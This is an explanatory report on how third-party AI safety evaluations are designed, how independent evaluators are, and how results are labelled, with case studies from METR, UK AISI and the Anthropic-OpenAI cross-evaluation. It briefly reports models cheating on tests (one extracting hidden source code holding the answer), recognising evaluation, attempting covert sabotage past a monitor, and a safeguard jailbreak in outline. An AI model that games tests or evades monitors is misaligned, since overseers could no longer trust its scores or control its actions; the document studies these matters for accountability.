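# Reporting third-party AI evaluations: who set the method, how independent the evaluator was, and how results are labelled

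## Outside testing of AI models and the parts of a test

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model built by a separate company (the developer). Developers also test their own models, and they usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the tests and the safeguards. The evaluator's results may appear in the system card as summarised by the developer, in the evaluator's own report, or in both.

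NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking may make it refuse certain requests from the public, and one that finds bad behaviour may postpone the release. Because the results can affect these decisions, it matters who chose the test method.

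### What a test consists of

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI an input and then applies grading logic to the output. One of its examples is an agent that books flights. An agent is a model that works through a job in several steps, using tools such as a browser, instead of answering a single question. The agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the grader checks only whether a reservation exists in the database.

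Before a test can run, somebody has to choose the question, the tasks, the model version, the harness, the budget, the scoring and the pass mark. The full set of these choices is the test's protocol.

The choice of tasks depends on the question being tested. A dozen plain return trips are enough to test whether the agent can book a flight at all. Testing whether an airline could let customers use the agent without supervision requires tasks with missed connections, refunds and people who change their minds halfway through.

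A model's name alone does not show which version was tested. Evaluators often work on an early snapshot, which may differ from the model later released to the public, and a developer can supply the same model with or without its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), teams testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks tried it both with and without its safety mitigations. Testing without them is useful because when a model refuses a dangerous request, that shows little about whether it could have carried it out.

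The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and retries. (An "evaluation harness" is different software, which runs the tasks and records the grades.) OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a job that the same model never completes in a simpler harness. If the airline's website times out once, for example, the agent fails unless its harness retries. Someone who saw only the scores from the two harnesses might attribute the difference to the model.

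The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that a model may use on a task. In a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran and OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from a test like that is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the test doesn't show how much better the model could do with a larger budget.

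Elicitation is the effort to get the strongest performance a model can give, through the harness, the budget, the prompts and anything else that helps. Weak elicitation lowers the score. In a test for a dangerous ability, the developer welcomes a low score, so it has little reason to complain about weak elicitation.

The next part of a test is scoring, where the choice of rule can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the flight agent gets three attempts at a booking, each with an independent 75% chance of success. Under a lenient rule that requires only one success, its expected score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Under a strict rule that requires all three attempts to succeed, it is 0.75³, or about 42%. With a pass mark of 90%, the agent passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one. Anthropic recommends the lenient rule for tools where one success is enough, and the strict rule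 for agents that customers have to rely on. That seems sensible, but a reader who sees only "98%" cannot tell which rule the tester used.

A grader's definition of success can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in a well-known benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the model's solution was better for the customer.

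A much larger difference appeared in June 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the hours a human would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, more than 270. All three estimates came from the same set of runs, so the scoring decision alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

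### Who the evaluators are

The field is small, and NPR reports one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the prominent ones are nonprofits. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she did so partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing these tests. METR concentrates on what models can do on their own and how much they speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, in which models covertly work against the people overseeing them. SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Transluce evaluates models and investigates incidents. It also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published a standard called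 AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an independent test, and evaluators adopt it voluntarily.

Companies also do this work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, lists the security firm Pattern Labs as testing models' ability to attack networks and find software vulnerabilities. The consulting firm Accenture joined the field in September 2026.

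Governments run their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, effects on society, and autonomous action. It also tests the strength of safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), through which nine countries and the European Union develop common approaches to measurement.

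Developers invite outside testers partly to avoid grading their own work. At a workshop that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI partly concedes this point when it lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the benefits of outside testing. Developers also want outside expertise. According to OpenAI, CAISI's specialists worked with the company to find and fix security holes in ChatGPT Agent.

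The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), gives a fuller list of purposes, saying that outside assessments may confirm a developer's claims, add "methodological independence" and supplement the developer's expertise. The first two purposes conflict in practice, because a developer that wants an outsider to confirm its result will hand over its method, and an outsider that uses its own method instead may answer a somewhat different question.

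### Two reports with the same words on them

Two reports can both truthfully state that a third party tested the flight agent, even if the tests were very different. Suppose the developer writes 100 test bookings, all simple return trips for one passenger, sets the pass mark at 90 and hires an outside firm to run them. The agent gets 94 right. Another evaluator writes its own 100 bookings, with infants, cancelled connections and indecisive customers, and counts a booking as right only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. It also sets the pass mark at 90, and the agent gets 51 right.

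The test with the simple return trips followed a developer-specified protocol, in which the developer made the main choices and the outsider carried them out. It is decent evidence that the developer did not invent or fudge its number, but almost no evidence about whether those 100 bookings were the right ones to try. The harder test, which followed an evaluator-designed protocol, does help answer that question, but only if the evaluator wrote fair tasks and gave the agent a proper harness, because a low score on a badly built test is no more informative than a high score on an easy one.

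OpenAI uses the phrase "third party assessments" both for outside teams that apply their own methods and for outside experts who review OpenAI's. When it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it ran the worst-case experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results without repeating the work. Its reason was that few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run them. Other tests mix the two arrangements. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts devised the attack on the model's safeguards and tested it on malicious requests that OpenAI supplied.

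### Four meanings of "independent"

Calling an evaluator "independent" does not clear this up, because the word is used in at least four senses, and an evaluator can be independent in one sense and quite dependent in another.

Independence of method depends on who made the choices in the protocol. METR had considerable independence when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol because it used its own tasks and scoring rules, although OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the harness.

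Financial independence concerns whether the evaluator's income depends on the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens, and it has disclosed that such benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Evaluators can also be tied to developers through donors and former colleagues, as Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*.

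Independence of access is the scarcest kind of independence, at least before a model's release, because only the developer has the model. How much access an evaluator gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology", according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. Access includes time, and too little time can shrink a test even if nobody interferes with the evaluator's methods. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

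An evaluator has independence of publication if it can release what it found. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it went out. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The test rates well for independence of method, fairly well for financial independence and poorly for independence of publication.

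An evaluator can avoid the developer's veto by working without the developer. METR labels each evaluation on its website either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and the three with no involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator working this way has only the access the public has, so it cannot examine internal incidents, unreleased versions or the developer's own monitoring. METR argues that some of the most important questions, such as whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, require such inside access.

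### Why the matter became pressing in autumn 2026

Evaluators were already struggling in the summer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models had begun to cheat more and to recognise when they were being tested, so evaluators had to guess how the same models would behave unobserved (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Demand for outside evaluators then jumped. In September, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access close to that of staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. By the end of the month, six companies had promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

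None of these pledges came with agreed rules, so evaluators tried to supply some. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, calls for full editorial control, access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, no payment that depends on findings, and narrow, time-limited redactions. It also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced Accenture as its first embedded partner. NPR noted that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools in companies, and that neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

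In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) said it was still unsettled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. He thinks only a legal mandate would change that.

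## Recording who decided each part of a test

Kokotajlo says developers can almost dictate the terms of outside testing. If so, readers of a particular report will want to know which terms the developer dictated. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. That may be right about the field, but individual tests differ a lot. A developer may choose only the model version for one test and everything except the tasks for another.

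A reader can go through the decisions behind a test in order and record who made each one (the developer, the evaluator or both) and whether they had already seen results. Seven of these decisions make up the protocol: question, tasks, model version, harness, budget, scoring and pass mark. Interpretation and publication also belong on the list because, although they come after the run, they determine what the public learns from it.

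### The nine decisions and their timing

A developer that asks a firm to test only whether the flight agent can book return trips has ruled out any finding about refunds, however well the firm does the test.

It helps to record who selected the tasks as well as who wrote them. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports results on CVE-Bench, an existing set of 40 website-hacking problems. It ran only 34 of them because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its own systems. That is probably harmless, but the developer still chose among tasks that somebody else wrote. OpenAI also ran 350 virology questions from SecureBio. SecureBio separately ran its own tests on the same model, so a reader who remembers only that SecureBio was involved will confuse two different arrangements.

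When a model is tested before release, the developer nearly always decides which version is tested. The entry should identify the snapshot and list the safeguards that were switched on. SecureBio, for example, tested two early snapshots of GPT-5.5 and planned to repeat the tests on the released model.

Developers as well as evaluators influence the harness and budget. OpenAI gives evaluators such as METR guidance on the setup, and it asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use the same interface. The request is reasonable, and an evaluator who follows it should enter "both" for the harness.

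When a decision was made matters most for the scoring method and the pass mark. A developer that sets a pass mark of 80 after seeing its flight agent score 84 has not tested anything. OpenAI decided in advance that a 30% improvement over the previous model on a biochemistry test would call for further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 percentage points. For a protein-binding test in the same system card, OpenAI proposes a threshold of 50% but does not say when it chose that number, so readers can't tell whether it did so beforehand, though it may well have.

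A decision made after a test has run can still be a good one. METR cut its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. An evaluator can disqualify a run for cheating only after it happens, but it can set the rule about cheating beforehand and report its later judgments about particular runs separately.

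"Before results" can be ambiguous, because there may be two sets of results. OpenAI gives outside teams a selection of its own test results before they start, to show them where it thinks the model has improved. A team that has read those has some idea of what it will find before it has any results of its own.

For interpretation, the entry should name whoever drew a conclusion from the score, such as "safe enough to release". For publication, it should name whoever decided what to publish and whose words to use.

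An entry of "Both" is more useful if it also names who made the final decision, since the word alone doesn't show this. "Not stated" is an acceptable entry and much better than a guess. It will be common because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards vary substantially in how they describe the role of outsiders and often omit details of the method. A note under the table can also record who ran the model, since that may not be who decided what was in the test.

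### What the existing categories leave open

Developers already sort outside assessments into types. In November 2025, OpenAI set out three: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, outside teams "apply their own methods" to a risk such as hacking or scheming, which suggests that the evaluator chose the tasks, harness and scoring. But OpenAI sets the scope, decides which model snapshots and how much access to provide, and approves what the team publishes. A reader who sees only the label "independent evaluation" would not know that three or four of the nine entries might list the developer.

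In a methodology review, such as the one for gpt-oss, outsiders comment on a protocol that the developer wrote. If their advice changes the protocol, the final version is partly their work, although the developer still chose which advice to take.

For expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model trained to answer any request. The specialists therefore wrote the tasks, and they also rated how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. They gave these ratings in structured surveys, which fed into OpenAI's own assessment of the risk. OpenAI does not say who wrote the survey questions. Their wording is part of the scoring, because an expert who has to choose between "some help" and "a great deal of help" may give a different impression from one who can write "it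 got the third step wrong".

OpenAI also works with outsiders in ways that its three forms don't cover. It lists red teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, and its work with CAISI and UK AISI as separate activities.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests (replication), reviewing its methods, or examining the whole argument from test results to a claim of safety. Robustness means testing the same claim differently, either with methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor" or by attacking the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

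A test's purpose suggests who decided each part of it but doesn't establish this. In a replication, the prompts and scoring are the developer's, but someone has to choose which results to rerun. The Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. That choice can only be made after the developer has its results, and it matters a good deal whether the developer or the assessor makes it.

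A developer may set part of the method in a robustness assessment, although the term sounds as if the evaluator sets all of it. The Forum suggests giving people who attack safeguards a policy document that defines acceptable and unacceptable content. If the developer wrote that document, the developer has decided what counts as a successful attack. The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to do open-ended robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, so a "robustness assessment" may involve no outside organisation.

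With supplementation, an outsider may design an entire test that the developer then owns, runs and interprets. The Forum acknowledges that developers can combine the three purposes, and it has promised a later publication mapping them to standard terms such as "verification" and "validation". The mapping should help, but it will still sort assessments by purpose. Even if an evaluator and a developer agree that a test was meant for confirmation, they still need to tell the reader which of them chose the pass mark.

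### The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

Before GPT-5.5 was released, UK AISI attacked its cyber safeguards and succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The entries below come from what OpenAI has published about the test.

| Decision | Who decided | Before or after results |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Not stated; OpenAI calls the testing a collaboration | Before |
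| Tasks | OpenAI supplied the malicious requests; UK AISI devised the attack | Requests before; attack during the test |
| Model version | OpenAI | Before, and again after, when it changed the safeguards |
| Harness | UK AISI, which built it with OpenAI's Codex | During the test |
| Budget | Not stated; the attack took six hours of expert work | Not stated |
| Scoring | Not stated who judged whether an answer broke the rules | Not stated |
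| Pass mark | None given | None given |
| Interpretation | OpenAI in its system card; UK AISI in its own evaluation | After |
| Publication | Both published; not stated whether either could block the other | After |

OpenAI's choice of the requests, if anything, strengthens this finding, because nobody can accuse UK AISI of picking requests that OpenAI never meant to block. A developer's decision deserves most suspicion when the result is one the developer wanted. If the safeguards had held, the same entry would have given readers reason to wonder whether OpenAI had supplied the requests that its filters handled best.

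The entry for the model version matters more here. After UK AISI broke the safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. It then gave UK AISI a version with a configuration fault, so UK AISI could not check whether the final setup worked. Its finding therefore applies only to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. In the next paragraph of the system card, OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity attack from its external red-teaming campaigns. Those campaigns were separate from UK AISI's testing, but a hurried reader could easily mistake their result for the missing check.

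UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, and the table for that test would look quite different. The institute used its own tasks and set its own limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI itself concluded that this may indicate an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. OpenAI supplied the model version, but the test otherwise comes close to a pure evaluator-designed protocol.

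OpenAI used another arrangement to test its biological safeguards. It supplied some of the prompts and scoring guides, and outside experts developed other scoring guides, which were then mapped to OpenAI's own list of biological risks. Someone who knew only that outside experts had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards could not tell these cases apart.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

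| Decision | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models | OpenAI testing Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Both agreed on the subject; Anthropic chose the behaviours, before | Both agreed on the subject; OpenAI chose the behaviours, before |
| Tasks | Anthropic, before; some designed around Claude's known faults | OpenAI, before; some found by attacking its own models |
| Model version | Anthropic chose four models; OpenAI relaxed some filters; before | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, chooser not stated; Anthropic relaxed some filters; before |
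| Harness | Anthropic, before; the main one built for Claude | OpenAI, before; its internal tools with few changes |
| Budget | Anthropic; about 1,250 conversations behind the misuse scores | OpenAI; 60 questions in about 20 variants each in one jailbreak test |
| Scoring | Anthropic, with Claude as judge; it withheld some scores after reading transcripts | OpenAI, with an automatic grader; it found grading errors after seeing scores |
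| Pass mark | None given | None given |
| Interpretation | Anthropic, after | OpenAI, after |
| Publication | Anthropic, after exchanging results with OpenAI | OpenAI, after the same exchange |

Both halves followed evaluator-designed protocols by the usual definition, since the company that built the tested models made few of the choices. METR's tests fall into the same category, but METR does not sell a competing model and did not develop its tests by studying the faults of its own products.

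A harness can make a model look less capable than it is, but it may also make the model look safer. Anthropic's main harness handled tools through plain text, in a format it had optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues think the harness almost certainly caused these errors. They made OpenAI's models look worse at using tools than they were. A separate test, of whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, used a different harness that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how capable the models were in that setup. A poor harness may therefore have made OpenAI's models look safer, because a model that struggles with its tools is less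 able to carry out sabotage.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's half. One set of conversations tested whether a user could talk a model out of its standing instructions. OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company reused them word for word on the others. Claude did very well, even beating o3. As OpenAI points out, one would expect this from attacks aimed at its own models, and Claude may have weaknesses that nobody was looking for.

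For the jailbreak test, OpenAI chose questions about things its own policies prohibit. The automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they found that the grader often marked tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often for Claude. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. OpenAI reached this conclusion after seeing the scores, but there is little reason to distrust it because it favoured a competitor and OpenAI disclosed it. Anyone who ranked the models by the original scores would still get the comparison wrong.

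Both companies included their own models for comparison, so each was an outside evaluator for some results and was testing itself for the rest, sometimes in the same chart. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the grader. Ghanem (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argues that an auditor built on the same family of models as the system it audits will share that system's failures. Anthropic's judge could not see which model it was grading, except in rare cases where a model named itself. That should prevent simple favouritism, but it wouldn't help if Claude missed a fault that it shared with the model under test.

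To their credit, both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Neither warning would survive in a label that said only "evaluator-designed".

### Whether two categories are enough

Using just two categories is reasonable because most people will not read a table with nine rows, and a short label is more useful to them than a table they skip. The labels also work well when one side made nearly all the choices, as with the simple return trips that the developer wrote for the flight agent.

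But such cases seem to be uncommon. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), studies of early audits found that many assessments described as external were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that more than two-thirds of them divided the evaluation among several parties. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. Most of the audits reviewed were proposals rather than completed work, so this is weak evidence about current practice. It suggests, though, that people who design audits expect to share the decisions.

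Adding a third category called "mixed" would not help much. It would have to cover both UK AISI's safeguard test, where the developer chose the requests, and the virology test in which OpenAI ran SecureBio's questions. In each case the developer and an outside organisation both handled part of the test, but the two tests have almost nothing else in common.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate authority over the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automatic scorers to use, how to analyse the results) from authority over content, meaning the tasks, data or languages that someone contributes to a framework set by others. They treat control of computers, funding and model access separately from both. They applied these distinctions to three joint testing exercises run by government institutes. In a July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute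 wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published reports, the institute leading the exercise ran those tasks. It also supplied the scoring tools and the framework. Other participants, such as the EU AI Office, ran tests that somebody else had designed, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design".

The automatic scoring in that exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were among the people best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues say the records don't show that this division of labour caused the errors. A report saying that Kenya "helped design" the test would be true, but it would omit Kenya's lack of control over the scoring tools, which is what a reader most needs to know. No AI company was in charge of this exercise, so the problem is not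 limited to commercial testing.

The detailed record could be kept and summarised by its lowest grade, but that would hide differences between tests. Ghanem uses this rule to grade an audit's independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor shares technology with the system it audits, and whether anyone can verify the evidence. The rule makes sense for those scales, because an auditor whom the developer controls isn't independent, however good the evidence is. But the developer supplies the model in practically every test before release, so if the rule were applied to the nine decisions, practically every such test would get the lowest grade. UK AISI's hacking test would get the same grade as a script the developer wrote itself.

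Who wrote a test matters much less when other people can inspect and run it. A test can be good whoever wrote it, and the cross-evaluation shows that a company can write tests that favour its rival. Anthropic has been releasing some of its materials, including the sabotage test. But evaluators keep many tasks secret, for good reasons: a published list of dangerous requests would help people who want to cause harm, and a model may learn published answers in training. For those tests, readers have to rely partly on who made the choices and what they stood to gain.

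A report therefore has to say who made each decision, and keep the two categories as headings for cases where one side made nearly all the main choices. Counting the rows ("six out of nine were the evaluator's") would be a mistake, because some decisions matter more than others. If a safeguard passed, the choice of attacks may matter more than all the other decisions combined. If a model scored badly on a hacking test, the harness and budget may matter most, since either could have lowered its score.

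## Reporting tests and reviews that follow the developer's method

In the flight agent's easy test, the outside firm just followed the developer's instructions. A report on such a test can support only the claim that this procedure, carried out as specified, gave this outcome. It cannot show that the procedure was adequate, let alone that the agent is safe.

A firm that writes "carried out as specified" is still vouching for how it ran the test. Suppose the airline's website was down during four of the bookings. If the firm dropped those four, the agent got 94 out of 96. If it counted them as failures, the agent got 94 out of 100 and might have done better on a working website. The developer's instructions may not cover this, in which case the firm has to decide how to count them and tell the reader what it decided.

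Accountants and testing laboratories also do paid work to a customer's instructions, and both professions have rules for reporting it.

### The rules for accountants and laboratories

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant checks an organisation's records by a fixed procedure without giving an opinion on them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out the rules in its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The client confirms that the procedures suit the purpose, the accountant performs them and reports factual findings, and readers draw their own conclusions. The standard also covers non-financial subjects, so an accountant could use it to report on how a lottery generates its draws.

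The standard includes a model letter for a check on purchasing. The accountant finds every contract worth more than $25,000, checks whether at least three contractors from an approved list bid for it, and reports what the records showed. The accountant does not assess whether three bids are enough to keep prices fair, or whether anyone has been splitting large purchases into contracts just under $25,000.

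The report must state that the accountant makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, expresses no opinion, and might have found other matters by doing more procedures. For the flight agent, the firm could write: "We ran the developer's 100 bookings once each, on the version it supplied. The database contained the correct reservation for 94. We express no view on whether these were the right bookings to try." It would then describe the six failures, because accountants must give details of any exceptions they find.

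The IAASB also warns against "certify" and "verify", which suggest an opinion that the accountant has not formed, and says "test" and "evaluate" are too vague unless the accountant explains what work was done and how much. A sentence like "outside experts evaluated the model" would need rewriting to include those details.

Accountants who disclaim responsibility for the procedures must still turn down a job if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for instance because the client chose them to bias readers. If the firm testing the flight agent knew that an airline would use the result to let customers book without supervision, it should have asked for harder test bookings or declined the work.

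The accounting model doesn't fit AI testing perfectly. In the standard's first sample report, the client is a body such as a regulator that wants to know about another party. Such a client has good reason to choose revealing procedures, so its confirmation that they are appropriate is some evidence that they are. When a developer hires a firm to run the developer's own test, its confirmation shows only that it approves of its own choices. And readers can hardly draw their own conclusions about tasks that the developer keeps secret.

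The IAASB also expects different accountants who perform the same procedures to get equivalent results, which is harder with AI. If the flight agent succeeds on 94% of such bookings in the long run, and each booking is independent, its score over runs of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100), or about 2.4 percentage points. A second firm that got 91 would therefore have no reason to doubt the first firm's result. A score that depends on judgement, such as an expert's rating of how much an answer would help a novice make a weapon, is hard to call a factual finding.

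*ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Under the standard, a laboratory is responsible for all the information in its report except what the customer provided. It must identify the customer's information and add a disclaimer where that information affects the results. For example, if a customer fills a bottle from a well and sends it to be tested for lead, the laboratory can report how much lead is in the bottled water but can't confirm that the well water has the same amount.

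An AI evaluator that followed the laboratory rule would include a disclaimer listing everything the developer supplied, including the model version, and explain how each item could have changed the result. In UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example, the disclaimer would cover the malicious requests that OpenAI supplied.

A laboratory must also state that its results relate only to the items tested. One laboratory thought it could leave this out because its report gave the product's serial number. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* requires the statement in every test report, even if the customer agrees in writing to waive it. The equivalent for AI would be a statement that the result applies only to the snapshot tested. Naming the snapshot wouldn't be enough, since many readers will assume that the released model is the same.

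The laboratory standard requires less when the method is bad. According to IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), which reproduces the standard clause by clause, a laboratory must inform the customer if it considers the requested method inappropriate or out of date. When the customer is an AI developer, the people who most need that warning are outside the company, so an evaluator with doubts about the method should put them in the report.

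### How far the choice of set-up can move a score

Readers can learn from a disclaimer that the developer chose the harness, but not how much that choice could have affected the results. A rough calculation helps them judge the possible effect.

Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards if a model scores 50% or more on a hacking test. The developer can choose among five equally defensible set-ups, with different harnesses, prompts and budgets. If their scores are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of the five is expected to be 1.163 standard deviations, or about 4.7 points, below the average. The expected lowest score is therefore about 47.3%, which is below the threshold.

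If the developer picks one set-up in advance, it has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50. If it runs all five and reports the lowest score, the chance is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. So the developer would usually avoid the extra safeguards without making up any results, and it could defend its set-up.

Whether an outside firm would catch this by rerunning the test depends on why the scores differed. If the differences came from luck in individual runs, the chosen set-up would score about 52 on average when rerun, so replication is a good check on luck. If they came from the set-ups themselves, the firm would get about 47 again and truthfully report that it had reproduced the developer's result, without detecting that the developer had chosen a flattering set-up.

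In practice, similar harnesses tend to give similar scores, which leaves less room for selection, but a developer may also try many more than five. With twenty, the expected gap grows to about 7.5 points. An engineer who stops improving the harness once the score looks acceptable is making much the same selection, even with no bad intention. The firm should therefore ask how many set-ups the developer tried and report all the scores, or say that the developer refused to provide them.

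### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

A rerun can't show whether the method was any good, so somebody has to examine the method itself. METR published such a review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments in October 2025. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and checked whether it reached "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy.

METR and other outside reviewers read an early draft of the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on a different model, o4-mini. They gave their advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI could still change the experiments in response.

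OpenAI set the limits of the review. A recommendation was in scope only if it would improve elicitation or add tests, it was relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. These limits ruled out recommending a three-month laboratory study, for example. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had in mind, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model and publishes the result.

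Within those limits METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High level, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. A fault in that one test could therefore affect how OpenAI classified a model. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version did turn out to overstate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. A firm that had faithfully rerun the earlier version would have reproduced the inflated scores. (In this case the correction was in OpenAI's favour, since it made the models look less dangerous.)

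OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight, five of them urgent, and METR considers another urgent one partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of its six for additional tests. METR's marking was fairly generous. It had asked for graphs of how scores in biology and hacking rise with more computing power at test time, and it counted this request as implemented although OpenAI published them for only one evaluation.

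In the urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The reviewers could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured danger but not on how much danger it would accept. Even if OpenAI had published its reasons, METR's task was only to check whether they were clear, not whether they were right.

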